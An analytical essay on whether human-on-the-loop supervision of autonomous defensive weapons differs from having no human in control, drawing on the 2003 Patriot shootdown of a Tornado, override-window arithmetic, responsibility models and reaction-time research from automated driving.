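# Whether human-on-the-loop weapon supervision differs from having no human in control

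## What can a person do who is on the loop of a weapon?

Some weapons can select a target and fire at it without a person's order. Most of them defend ships, bases and vehicles against incoming missiles, rockets and shells, and armed forces usually have someone at a console who watches the weapon and can stop it. Military writers call this having a human "on the loop", where the loop is the cycle of finding a target, deciding about it and acting. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) counted at least 30 countries that had such defences or were developing them. Their examples include the American Aegis system on warships, the American Patriot system on land, the Dutch Goalkeeper gun and the Russian Arena, which protects armoured vehicles. With one disputed exception, a South Korean sentry robot, these weapons fire at objects, not people.

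People disagree about how much human supervision of a weapon matters. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early case for banning "killer robots", classed as "fully autonomous" both weapons that no person can stop and weapons with a human on the loop whose supervision is so limited that nobody is effectively in control. The collapse claim takes this view to its conclusion, that having only seconds to stop a weapon amounts to no human control at all. Defenders of these weapons answer that a supervising person still limits what the weapons do. Judging between these views requires knowing what the person at the console can do, and when.

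Shortly before three in the morning on 23 March 2003, an American Patriot crew in Kuwait was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its display showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The system sent the object an identification request and got no reply. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired and killed the two airmen of a British Tornado returning to base.

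By that account, people launched the missile. US Central Command's investigators agreed that the crew "fired in perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). If the Patriot had instead been set to fire by itself at whatever met its criteria, the crew would have had the same console, symbol and minute, but the missile would have launched if no one acted.

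### In, on and out of the loop

Having a person in the loop differs from having one on the loop in what happens if that person does nothing. With a person in the loop, the weapon doesn't fire, because it waits for someone to approve each engagement, meaning each firing at a particular target. With a person on the loop, the weapon fires by itself unless that person, the supervisor, stops it. With everyone out of the loop, the weapon fires by itself and no one can stop it once it is operating. Scharre and Horowitz mention the land mine as an old example. A more elaborate one is the Israeli Harpy, which flies a search pattern over a wide area until it finds an enemy radar and then dives into it.

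DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, traces the loop vocabulary to a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA. He wants the US Department of Defense to drop it, partly because a person's place depends on how one draws the loop. With adaptive cruise control, if the process is driving the car, the driver is in the loop. If the process is only keeping speed and distance, the same driver, doing the same things, is on the loop. Drawing the loop around a single engagement removes most of this ambiguity for weapons. A commander who switches on a missile defence system has made a weighty decision, but that does not put him in the loop for any particular shot.

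DiNapoli's other complaint, that the terms set no minimum for what the person must contribute, is harder to answer. Someone who approves every target on a screen without reading it still counts as in the loop. In international talks on autonomous weapons, the United States similarly said that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" exercises little judgment, if any (quoted in Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020, *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*).

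The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" also don't indicate how much time the person has. The operator of Israel's Iron Dome, as Human Rights Watch described it in 2012, is in the loop because the interceptor waits for his command. But he receives a recommendation a split second after the system detects a rocket and must decide almost immediately. A supervisor on the loop of a slower engagement could have far longer to decide.

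### One engagement, step by step

The Patriot system is a good example of where a person can step in. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the system for the US Army over more than 35 years, describes the cycle its crews go through.

The process begins when the radar picks up an echo. From successive echoes the system builds a track, a representation of the object with a position, height, speed and heading. A track can misrepresent the object, or appear when there is no object at all. In 2003, for example, radar interference caused one Patriot unit's system to show a ballistic missile that did not exist.

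Software then classifies the track by comparing its flight with stored criteria for aircraft, ballistic missiles, anti-radiation missiles and so on. How well this works depends on how narrow the criteria are. The British board of inquiry found that the anti-radiation missile criteria in the Patriot computer in Kuwait were much too broad. They covered the many such missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado beginning its descent towards its airfield also met them.

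In identification friend or foe (IFF), a ground station sends an interrogation signal, and a transponder aboard a friendly aircraft answers with the right code. IFF has five modes, which can work alone or together; the coalition in Iraq used Mode 1, which is unencrypted, and Mode 4, which is encrypted. A correct answer is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence of an enemy, because a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder is silent too. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning, and the Patriot battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes that might have worked instead. Identification and classification also overlap in practice, since Patriot's software used the missing reply as one of its grounds for classifying the track as a missile.

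Up to this point, neither setting requires anyone's approval. People can add knowledge from outside the radar, such as where friendly aircraft should be, what other units report, and whether the enemy owns the kind of missile on the display.

In semi-automatic mode, the system proposes an engagement and launches only if an operator authorises it, so the operator is in the loop. In automatic mode, it engages any track that meets its criteria without further approval, unless someone halts it. A veto prevents or aborts a single engagement, and in automatic mode it is the only way the supervisor can affect that shot.

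A supervisor can sometimes stop an attack after launch. According to Hawley, a Patriot operator can abort a missile on its way to the target, whichever mode launched it. McCarthy's MIT thesis on the Tornado accident lists enough operator control to terminate an ongoing engagement among the requirements for preventing such accidents. Many weapons do not meet this requirement. Scharre and Horowitz distinguish munitions with a communications link, which people can redirect or abort in flight, from "fire and forget" munitions, which nobody can recall. Gunfire cannot be recalled either, so the supervisor of a Phalanx, the US Navy's radar-directed gun against incoming missiles, can prevent the next burst but cannot stop rounds already in the air.

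### The override window

How useful a veto is depends first on how long the supervisor has to use it. This time, called the override window, runs from when the supervisor can first know of an engagement until the last moment anyone can stop it.

The time a supervisor has to override a weapon starts when the console first indicates an engagement, because nobody can veto an engagement they don't know about. The seconds the radar and software spend forming and classifying a track before then are of no use to the supervisor. Suppose the radar picks up an object at second 0, the console first marks it as a target at second 6, the weapon launches a missile at second 10, and the crew can abort the missile until second 18. The override window is 18 − 6 = 12 seconds, although the engagement takes 18. If the weapon is a gun, whose rounds nobody can call back, the window closes at second 10 and lasts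 4 seconds. If the console marks the target only as the gun opens fire, the window for the first rounds is zero, and the supervisor is out of the loop for that part of the engagement even if the stop button works.

The design of the display matters as much as the speed of the missile, because a late alert shortens the window for overriding the weapon and a missing one can eliminate it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe "errors of omission", in which a person fails to act because the automation gave no alert. Inattention is a separate problem, since a supervisor who looks away has a window but fails to use it. The window also opens before the supervisor has any reason to think the engagement is mistaken, so they must read the track, come to doubt it and reach for the control before the window closes.

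Some supervisors have very little time to intervene. Human Rights Watch quotes Peter W. Singer, a writer on robotic warfare, as saying that a decision to override the C-RAM, a land version of the Phalanx, "must be made in only half a second". The German Mantis, built to protect bases in Afghanistan, could fire within 4.5 seconds of detecting a target about three kilometres away, so its supervisor could have less than 4.5 seconds before the first round. Human Rights Watch's sources left it unclear whether the supervisor could override the Mantis at all.

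### Why anyone would choose automatic mode

Armed forces accept such windows because the defence can fail if it waits for approval. A shell three kilometres away and closing at, say, 300 metres a second lands in ten seconds, and the defending gun must hit it well before that. Scharre and Horowitz say the defences they list must react so quickly that people could not physically approve each engagement and still defend effectively. Hawley, a critic of careless automation, says the same of Patriot against ballistic missiles, a process too complex and too quick for a person to take a direct part in.

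The problem is worse when many missiles arrive at once. If an operator needs five seconds to approve each engagement and twelve missiles arrive within 30 seconds, he needs a full minute but has only half of one. Analysts call this a saturation attack, and Hawley counts it among the situations that clearly require a high level of automation. He adds that supervisors can also distrust the system so much that they don't give it the freedom it needs to respond. An unused veto is therefore not proof of negligence, because in many engagements the operator is right not to intervene.

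The word "autonomous" regularly misleads in this field. Accounts of the Tornado accident mention the "autonomous" operation of the Patriot battery, which the British board listed among the contributory factors. The board meant that the battery was working on its own. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, and it could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery, so the crew had a poorer picture of the airspace. The trade news site FlightGlobal reported that the missing equipment had restricted the battery to "autonomous mode", and that this caused the wrong classification. A reader could easily take that to mean a machine firing by itself. But a battery can run in automatic mode or have people approve every launch, whether or not it is cut off from its headquarters.

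### Three ways to be distinct

Whether supervision differs from having no human in control depends on the kind of difference meant, and people who argue about it often mean different kinds.

The collapse claim may be about outcomes, in particular wrongful engagements, meaning engagements of a friendly, civilian or non-existent target. Suppose a weapon in automatic mode selects *N* targets, a share *p* of them wrongly, and the supervisor stops a share *q* of the wrong ones in time. Then *N* × *p* × (1 − *q*) wrongful engagements go through. With everyone out of the loop, *q* is zero. In this sense the collapse claim is a factual claim that *q* stays near zero when the override window lasts only seconds, and evidence can bear on it. Firlej and Taeihagh draw a related distinction between direct control, which includes whether an operator can override the machine, and indirect control, which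 is the trust one can have in its performance. Roughly, *q* corresponds to direct control and *p* to indirect control. A very reliable weapon could do little harm even if the supervisor had no working veto.

The sum leaves out two things. Supervisors can stop a correct engagement and let the incoming missile through. They can also change *N*. Scharre and Horowitz concede that a supervisor may be too late to prevent the early wrongful shots, but point out that he can shut the system down before it fires more. A test applied to one shot at a time would miss that.

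Human-on-the-loop supervision can also differ from having no human in control in who is held responsible, because superiors can ask why someone with a veto did not use it. After one of the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, an Army board recommended a reprimand for an officer who had not aborted the missile in flight, and Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted. No such dispute could arise over a weapon that nobody was able to stop. Still, a person can be blamed without having been in control.

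The distinction may instead be a legal one, which depends on how the rules classify weapons. Human Rights Watch (2013) read the US Department of Defense's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons as giving human-supervised weapons a separate name but still counting them as autonomous. The department updated the directive in 2023. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complains that officials and commentators still say US policy requires a human in the loop, when it does not.

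An answer in one of these senses is of little help in answering the others. An officer whose veto comes too late to save anyone may still be accountable for the shot, and the rules may or may not have a separate name for the weapon.

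## Why do critics say that a veto of a few seconds is no control?

In 2012 Human Rights Watch counted weakly supervised weapons as "fully autonomous" without saying how weak the supervision had to be. It left out defences that give a person only seconds to act, though they seem to fit the description. It called the Phalanx, the C-RAM and Iron Dome "automatic", a step short of autonomy, and thought they seemed less dangerous to civilians because they are stationary and defensive. It still doubted that the person at the console did much. Singer, who put the C-RAM's veto at half a second, added that few operators are willing to challenge "what they view as the better judgment of the machine". This is a separate problem from speed, because an operator who trusts the machine too much would let a wrongful engagement through even with a minute to spare.

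The roboticist Noel Sharkey made both complaints more precise in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018). He wrote it for governments discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations, and it includes a scale of five levels of control, with the supervisor at level 4.

| Level | Who does what | Position of the person | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | in the loop | ideal |
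| 2 | The program lists targets and a person chooses among them | in the loop | acceptable if the person really deliberates |
| 3 | The program picks a target and a person must approve it | in the loop | unacceptable |
| 4 | The program picks a target and a person has limited time to veto | on the loop | unacceptable |
| 5 | The program picks a target and attacks with no person involved | out of the loop | unacceptable |

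Sharkey's case against level 4 relies on psychologists' distinction between fast, automatic reasoning and slow, deliberate reasoning. Deliberate reasoning needs attention, and stress or hurry easily disrupts it. When people reason automatically, they suppress doubt, build a story from fragments, tend to believe what they are told and overlook missing evidence. Sharkey gives the example of a man firing a rifle, who looks like a fighter until a glance around shows that he is shooting at a wolf among his goats. A supervisor with only a few seconds to veto an attack has no time to look around and discover this.

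Sharkey also objects to level 4 because the attack goes ahead unless someone intervenes, which he says undermines the presumptions by which the law of war protects civilians. This objection would apply even if the supervisor had an hour to decide. It is stronger when the target might be an airliner than when it is a mortar shell.

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) adopted Sharkey's scale with slight changes, but they proposed "if-then" rules instead of judging each level the same way in every case. Under these rules, the mission, the place and the weapon's tasks determine how much human control the law requires for a particular use. A short veto might therefore be enough for a weapon in one place but not for the same weapon elsewhere.

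*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) makes this argument most fully for air defence. The two political scientists catalogued 28 air defence systems from open sources and studied five shootdowns of civilian and friendly aircraft. They say human control has become "meaningless" in two ways. First, the systems work too fast, and operators have too much to do, for anyone to deliberate. Second, operators handed more tasks to the machine with each upgrade, gradually weakening human supervision, and armed forces came to regard this as normal without ever deciding that it should be.

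For evidence on speed, Bode and Watts cite how long a system in automatic mode takes to go from detecting a target to engaging it. The reported time is around six seconds for several short-range defences, including the Goalkeeper, the French Crotale and the Russian Pantsir-S1, and nine to ten seconds for the longer-range Russian S-400. As with the Mantis, the supervisor has even less time than this before the first shot. Bode and Watts also ask how someone who does almost nothing for most of a shift could maintain situation awareness, which means knowing what is present, what it means and what it will do next. They limit their claim to specific targeting decisions, and they acknowledge that these systems enter automatic mode only when crews switch them into it, and then work only within set parameters.

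By 2026 critics were applying the argument to AI targeting as well as air defence. In April the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that supervision works on paper but "collapses" into rubber-stamping in practice. It wrote that operators who cannot take in and override a recommendation in the time they have "are witnessing an automated decision". In August Michael Carey extended the criticism to weapons that wait for approval. He wrote in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) that an operator who approves machine-chosen targets in seconds is often "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature".

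ARI and Carey largely agree on the problem but recommend nearly opposite solutions. ARI wants Congress to guarantee people at least five seconds before an autonomous engagement. Carey thinks approving engagements one by one is unworkable on a battlefield full of jamming and drones, and he wants to attach responsibility to decisions that commanders make earlier, when they have time to think.

### The argument in steps

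The collapse claim is easier to judge when its premises are written out.

1. A person controls an engagement only if that person's judgement can decide whether it happens.
2. A supervisor's judgement can decide this only if the supervisor notices the engagement, assesses the target and uses the veto before the override window closes.
3. When the window lasts a few seconds, supervisors cannot do all this, or they manage it so rarely that it makes no practical difference.
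4. So a supervisor with such a window does not control the engagement.
5. When everyone is out of the loop, nobody controls the engagement either.
6. So, as far as control goes, the two arrangements are the same.

Premise 1 requires more than the power to change what happens. Someone who hit the stop button at random would change plenty of outcomes without judging any of them. According to Bode and Watts, judgement requires more than a way to abort. Operators must also know how the system picks targets and where it tends to go wrong, understand the situation around them, and be able to question the machine's choice rather than simply trust it. A critic who accepts this can say that a supervisor who doesn't meet these requirements lacks control even if the stop button works.

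Premise 3 is a factual claim that experiments on response times can test. But "seconds" covers a wide range, and a half-second window is very different from a nine-second one.

Step 6 relies on an unlisted assumption that control over single engagements is the control that matters. Bode and Watts defend this assumption, since they regard what a person can do at the point of use as decisive, ahead of control exercised earlier, for instance in development. Scharre and Horowitz's observation that a supervisor can shut the weapon down after a bad shot counts against the assumption, as does Carey's proposal. Someone could therefore accept every premise about the single shot and still think that supervised weapons differ from unsupervised ones.

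### Three ways for a veto to fail

A supervisor may fail to stop a wrongful engagement because they lack time, lack independent information, or have learned not to intervene. Critics often don't separate these reasons. ARI, for example, attributes rubber-stamping to short decision windows, automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence) and the gap between machine speed and human thought.

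Of the critics' objections, only the lack of time depends directly on the number of seconds. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) shows that the cause of the hurry also matters, in the case of systems that recommend actions and leave the decision to people. In nuclear early warning, time is inherently short because a missile typically takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact. In other cases, commanders create the shortage. The paper relies on investigations by the magazines +972 and Local Call, in which anonymous Israeli sources said that superiors judged them by how many targets they produced in Gaza, and that they often spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a program had marked for bombing. The army could have allowed an hour, since nothing about those targets required a decision in 20 seconds, but the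 supervisor of a gun that shoots down shells can't be given more time.

Amoroso and colleagues also doubt that faster machines give people more time. A warning system that is almost always right can still raise a rare false alarm, and someone has to check for that before responding. This check may use up all the time the machine saved.

If everything a supervisor knows about a track comes from the system that classified it, he can look at the symbol for a minute and learn little more than he knew after five seconds. An independent source of evidence changes this. Bode and Watts quote the maker of the Crotale, which says that radar shows that something is flying, while an added infrared camera lets the operator see whether it is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone. ARI makes a similar point with a road sign. Researchers have used strips of tape to make image-recognition software mistake a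 stop sign for a speed limit sign. A person would see through the trick, but only if he could see the sign itself and not just the software's label for it.

The Patriot shootdown of a British Tornado is a standard example of a crew having too little time to veto. Sharkey cites it this way, and ARI says the operator had less than ten seconds from detection to impact. But the British board of inquiry put the crew's decision time at about one minute. If the board was right, the case is weak evidence about windows of a few seconds and better evidence that a crew can have time and still lack the facts it needs.

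Supervisors may also hold back out of habit or self-interest. Hawley concluded from his years with Patriot that an automated system in the hands of a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. Scharre told the news site Breaking Defense that it is unreasonable to expect someone to do nothing 99 per cent of the time "and then leap in", and that a complacent person at the controls provides only "the illusion of human judgment". According to Amoroso and colleagues, operators can expect personal blame for wrongly overriding a recommendation but can blame the machine if they let a harmful one through. An officer worried about their career therefore has reason not to intervene when in doubt, however long the veto window is.

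The three problems affect one another. Research that ARI cites found that people rely more on automation when they have less time to decide, and a crew with more time can sometimes get missing information by phoning a neighbouring unit. But more time alone would not have helped the reviewers in the Gaza reports much. One source said they used their 20 seconds to check that the target was male. According to the same reports, the program was wrong about one time in ten, and checking the target's sex would miss most of these errors however long it took.

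### A simple model of the veto

Some arithmetic shows how the three problems combine. Earlier, *q* stood for the whole share of wrongful engagements that the supervisor stops. It is more useful to split that share into two factors, so from here on *q* has a narrower meaning:

- *q* is the chance that the supervisor responds inside the override window.
- *h* is the chance that a supervisor with enough time recognises a wrongful engagement and stops it.
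- *f* is the chance that a supervisor with enough time wrongly stops a correct engagement.

Supervision then stops a share *q* × *h* of wrongful engagements, but also stops a share *q* × *f* of correct ones. The number of wrongful engagements that go through changes from *N* × *p* × (1 − *q*) to *N* × *p* × (1 − *q* × *h*).

The three problems critics raise affect the variables differently. Too little time lowers *q*. A lack of independent information lowers *h* towards *f*, because a supervisor who cannot tell good engagements from bad ones will stop both at the same rate. Deference to the machine lowers both *h* and *f* towards zero.

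The following numbers are invented. Suppose that response times have a median of 6 seconds and are log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, here with a standard deviation of 0.5. About two thirds of responses then take between 3.6 and 9.9 seconds. Suppose also that *h* = 0.3 and *f* = 0.02. For a window of 5 seconds, *q* is the part of a standard bell curve below (ln 5 − ln 6) / 0.5 = −0.36, which is 36%. The veto then stops 0.36 × 0.3, or about 11%, of wrongful engagements.

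| Override window | Supervisor responds in time (*q*) | Wrongful engagements stopped (*q* × *h*) | Correct engagements lost (*q* × *f*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | almost 0% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 2 s | 1% | 0.4% | 0.03% |
| 5 s | 36% | 11% | 0.7% |
| 10 s | 85% | 25% | 1.7% |
| 60 s | almost 100% | 30% | 2.0% |

On these numbers, the collapse claim holds for a half-second window, in which supervision makes almost no difference. At 5 seconds, supervision stops about one wrongful engagement in nine, which is poor, though whether it counts as control depends on the standard applied. Beyond 10 seconds, extra time adds very little because the supervisor nearly always responds in time and *h* becomes the limit. Even a one-hour window would let 70% of wrongful engagements through. Improving on that would require supervisors who know more or are more willing to act. Doubling *h* to 0.6 would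 raise the share stopped in 5 seconds from 11% to 21%.

A longer veto window also means losing more correct engagements. Suppose 20 of 1,000 engagements are wrongful. With a 5-second window, the supervisor stops about 2 of the wrongful ones and loses about 7 correct ones. With a 60-second window, the supervisor stops 6 wrongful ones and loses about 20 correct ones. In both cases the defence loses roughly three correct engagements for each wrongful one it prevents, because *q* multiplies both numbers. Whether that is a good trade depends on what an incoming missile would hit and who is in the aircraft that the supervisor saves.

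The model also applies to an operator in the loop who is as quick and as good a judge as the supervisor, but whose approval the weapon must wait for. With a 5-second window, a wrongful engagement goes through only if this operator responds in time and misses the mistake, which happens in 0.36 × 0.7, or about 25%, of cases. On the loop the figure is 89%. But only 35% of correct engagements go through in the loop, compared with 99% on the loop. So the default, which Sharkey objects to on legal grounds, makes a large practical difference when time is short. With 60 seconds it makes almost none, since the operator nearly always responds and both arrangements let through about 70% of wrongful engagements.

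The model is highly simplified. In it, speed and recognition are independent, although hard cases presumably take longer to judge. The value of *h* is also fixed, although a crew with more time might gather more evidence. Six seconds is a placeholder for an experimental value.

### Measuring a person's share in the outcome

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) quantifies how much a person contributes to what an automated system does. It measures causal responsibility, meaning a person's actual influence on outcomes, as opposed to the duties that come with a post. An operator can have those duties but little influence, and Douer and Meyer warn that such operators may become "moral crumple zones", people who absorb the legal and moral blame when a system fails.

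Their measure relies on entropy, which in information theory is the amount of uncertainty about an outcome. For an outcome whose possibilities have probabilities *p*, it is

H = −Σ *p* × log₂ *p*

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. Let Z be what finally happens to a track, engaged or not engaged, and let Y be the automation's classification of it, target or not. The person's share in the outcome is then

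Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

The denominator is the uncertainty about whether the weapon will engage a track. The numerator is the uncertainty that remains once we know how the automation classified the track. In the model, this remaining uncertainty comes from the person. The ratio is 0 if the automation's classification settles the outcome, and 1 if the outcome is independent of the automation.

A small case, again with invented numbers, shows the calculation. The automation classifies half of all tracks as targets. The weapon never engages the other half, and the supervisor vetoes one in ten of the engagements that would follow. (Douer and Meyer also let the person order an engagement that the automation has passed over, which this case omits.)

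- For a track that the automation does not classify as a target, the outcome is certain, so the entropy is 0.
- For a track that it does classify as a target, the entropy is −0.1 × log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 = 0.47 bits.
- Each kind makes up half of the tracks, so H(Z|Y) = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.47 = 0.235 bits.
- The weapon engages 45% of all tracks, so H(Z) = −0.45 × log₂ 0.45 − 0.55 × log₂ 0.55 = 0.99 bits.
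- Resp(Z) = 0.235 / 0.99, or about 0.24.

The score falls to 0.04 if the supervisor vetoes only one engagement in a hundred, and to 0, the same as with nobody in the loop, if the supervisor never vetoes. By this measure, the collapse of on-the-loop supervision into having no human in control is a matter of degree.

The score doesn't measure whether the vetoes were good. A supervisor who vetoed one engagement in ten at random would also score 0.24. A low score can even be a good sign, because the supervisor of a very accurate weapon will seldom have a reason to interfere. *Resp* therefore can't replace *h* and *f*, which separate good vetoes from bad ones.

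In their calculations for a weapon, Douer and Meyer describe the person and the automation by their sensitivity, *d′*, which measures how well each can tell targets from everything else. When the automation is more than twice as sensitive as the person, the person's share drops below 20%, and when it is more than three times as sensitive, the share is close to zero. When the person is more than three times as sensitive as the automation, the share is close to 100%. Time is not a factor in these calculations, so even a supervisor with unlimited time and full authority to override contributes almost nothing if the machine is a much better judge and the supervisor acts rationally on that fact.

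However, if the supervisor weighs mistakes very differently from the designers, the person's share can rise from under 10% to between 40% and 50%, even when the automation is three times as sensitive. This could happen if the supervisor considers a wrongful engagement far worse than the designers do. The paper describes this result as non-intuitive. Such a supervisor has a reason to go against an accurate machine, because it was designed with different priorities.

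Douer and Meyer also found that a person in the loop and a person on the loop can have the same score, because in both arrangements the person combines the automation's classification with his own information and makes the final decision. They conclude that the two arrangements sometimes differ less than people think. But the result depends on ignoring time. In the 5-second example above, the two arrangements led to very different outcomes, since a supervisor who is too slow never makes the final decision.

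The calculation also assumes that the person behaves rationally, knows how accurate the automation is, can always override it, and draws on information unrelated to the automation's own. All the probabilities are assumed to stay the same over time. Douer and Meyer describe perfect rationality, perfect knowledge of the automation and optimal use of information as a best case. Assuming independent information is generous for air defence, where much of what an operator sees comes from the same radar that feeds the classification software. Without that assumption the person's share would be even smaller, so the model supports the complaint about missing information more than the complaint about missing time.

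There is little evidence on how well the model fits real people. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), Douer and Meyer ask whether a model of ideal behaviour can also predict what people actually do, and they have since reported that a first empirical analysis suggests it can. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), an early application of the model, covered only a simple automation and a single type of failure. The model does not yet include time, the extension that matters most for the collapse claim. Douer and Meyer say that adding it would mean setting a limit on how much information a person can take in per second.

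## How quickly can a person notice a machine's mistake and stop it?

The claim that on-the-loop supervision collapses into having no human in control depends on supervisors being unable to respond within a few seconds. Psychologists have timed each part of such a response, though seldom with weapons. A person has to notice that the machine is doing something, understand the situation well enough to see that it is a mistake, decide to intervene, and act. These parts can overlap, because people can reach for a control while still deciding, so the total time can be shorter than the sum of the parts. Acting takes less than a second, but understanding the situation can take twenty seconds.

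Most of the recent measurements come from automated driving, in which a car steers itself until it meets something it cannot handle and the driver has to take over. The driver resembles a supervisor on the loop because the machine carries on unless the person steps in before a deadline. But a radar operator sees only what the system displays, while a driver can look at the road directly.

### Pressing a button

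Someone who is waiting for a light, with a finger already on the button, presses it about a fifth of a second after the light comes on. Choosing among several signals takes longer. In 1952 the British psychologist W. E. Hick showed that for *n* equally likely signals, each with its own response, the time is roughly

T = *b* × log₂(*n* + 1)

where *b* is usually somewhere near 0.15 seconds. For eight signals this gives 0.15 × 3.17, or about half a second.

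People are slower when the response involves more than moving a finger. In an experiment cited in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), drivers of an automated car took an average of 0.87 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.24, to brake when a conspicuous red stop sign appeared. If those times followed a bell curve, about one driver in sixteen would have braked within half a second, the time Singer gave for overriding the C-RAM.

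A supervisor with a hand on the stop button could react faster than the drivers, but only by pressing it at the signal, without judging whether the engagement was correct. He would then stop every engagement the console announced, which switching the weapon off would also do.

### Watching for a rare event

These times also depend on the person paying attention. During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators could keep spotting faint echoes, so the psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test. For two hours, observers watched a pointer move around a blank dial in regular steps and had to report its occasional double steps. They missed more double steps as time went on, and much of the decline came within the first half-hour.

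Mackworth's signal, the double step, was faint and brief. A console alarm that sounds when a target is marked is much harder to miss, so a modern supervisor will usually know that an engagement has begun. The supervisor's equivalent of the double step is one wrong track among many right ones, and no alarm identifies the error.

People find it harder to stay attentive when a machine is reliable. Kahn and colleagues write that Tesla's president tested the company's Autopilot in 2016 and reported driving past his exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls. In the first fatal American crash involving Autopilot, the driver had been watching a film and had ignored repeated alerts. Military discipline presumably keeps operators from watching films, but it can't guarantee that a person who has watched a hundred correct engagements will examine the next one.

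According to the review *Simulating automated vehicle take-overs*, "silent failures", in which the car gives no warning, significantly affect how long drivers take to respond. A wrongful engagement is silent in this sense because the weapon announces the engagement without detecting that it is wrong. By contrast, a car that signals its driver to take over has already detected a problem.

### Taking back the wheel

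Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants, nearly all in driving simulators. They defined takeover time as the time from the car's request, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. Average takeover times for the 520 conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72.

Several conditions changed the time by a second or more:

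- Drivers holding a device such as a phone took 1.33 seconds longer.
- Drivers taking over for the second time were 1.00 second faster than the first time.
- Drivers with little time available responded 1.35 seconds sooner than drivers with plenty.
- Drivers who heard or felt the warning responded about 1.4 seconds sooner than drivers who only saw it, though few experiments tested this.

Most of these effects suggest that a trained crew that expects attacks and hears an alarm would respond faster. The mean response time was 2.25 seconds in urgent situations, where a collision was no more than eight seconds away or the experimenters had asked for the quickest possible response.

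It is possible to estimate from this how many people respond in time. Response times are skewed, because a few people take very long, so the mean lies above the median. Zhang and colleagues found from 14 experiments that it was 1.123 times as large. If the times are log-normal, the mean is exp(σ²/2) times the median, where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithms. This gives

σ = √(2 × ln 1.123) = 0.48

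which is close to the 0.5 assumed in the earlier model of the veto. But the median for urgent takeovers is 2.25 / 1.123 = 2.0 seconds, a third of the six seconds that the model used as a placeholder. On this curve, 7% of drivers act within one second, 80% within three and 97% within five.

Real drivers probably include more slow responders than this. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020), who both worked on the meta-analysis, warn that individuals may take much longer than the averages suggest, and that crashes are by nature outliers. Response times vary widely when nothing is urgent. Eriksson and Stanton found that drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control in such conditions, according to the trade publication EE World.

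Part of this spread comes from drivers choosing how quickly to respond. In an earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, drivers given 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds to take over used on average 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds, or between 38% and 51% of the time available. So the slow times in some experiments don't show that people couldn't have responded faster. Zhang and colleagues therefore call for research that separates drivers' ability to take over from their motivation.

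However, the *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, found that shorter takeover times were associated with harsher braking and steering, less steady lane-keeping and a moderate increase in crashes. It also found that urgent requests lengthened takeover times by about 37%, contrary to Zhang and colleagues' finding. The two analyses may have classified urgency differently, and the 2.25-second figure remains somewhat uncertain until their results are reconciled.

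Even without that disagreement, 2.25 seconds is the time to do something. It isn't the time to work out whether doing it is right.

### Understanding the scene

Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, tested how long people take to understand a traffic scene. They showed 34 people animated clips of motorway traffic from the driver's seat. The clips lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds and contained four or six other cars. After each clip, participants placed the cars on a plan of the road and marked each as slower than their own car, faster, or about the same speed.

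Different kinds of knowledge took different times:

- Participants' sense of which lane each car was in stopped improving after about 3 seconds.
- Their count of the cars stopped improving after about 7 seconds.
- Their placing of the cars along the road stopped improving after about 12 seconds.
- Their judgement of relative speed was still improving at 20 seconds, the longest clip.

Participants were also poor judges of their own understanding. Those who said they had had enough time did not reproduce the traffic significantly better than those who said they had not. A supervisor's confidence that he has seen enough to understand a situation is therefore weak evidence that he understands it.

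Remembering where every car was is hard, and a driver may not need to do it to act well. In *Take over!*, Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) tested this with 32 participants. In some clips, a car ahead braked to a stop in the participant's lane, and cars alongside sometimes blocked one or both ways round it. Participants then had five seconds to choose whether to steer left, steer right, only brake or do nothing.

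Participants chose badly after one-second clips. After clips of three to nine seconds, they chose correctly about 95% of the time when there was no hazard and 75% to 80% of the time when there was one. Longer clips helped little, probably because the cars blocking the way out became apparent only at the end. Choosing took about two seconds on average, on top of the viewing time.

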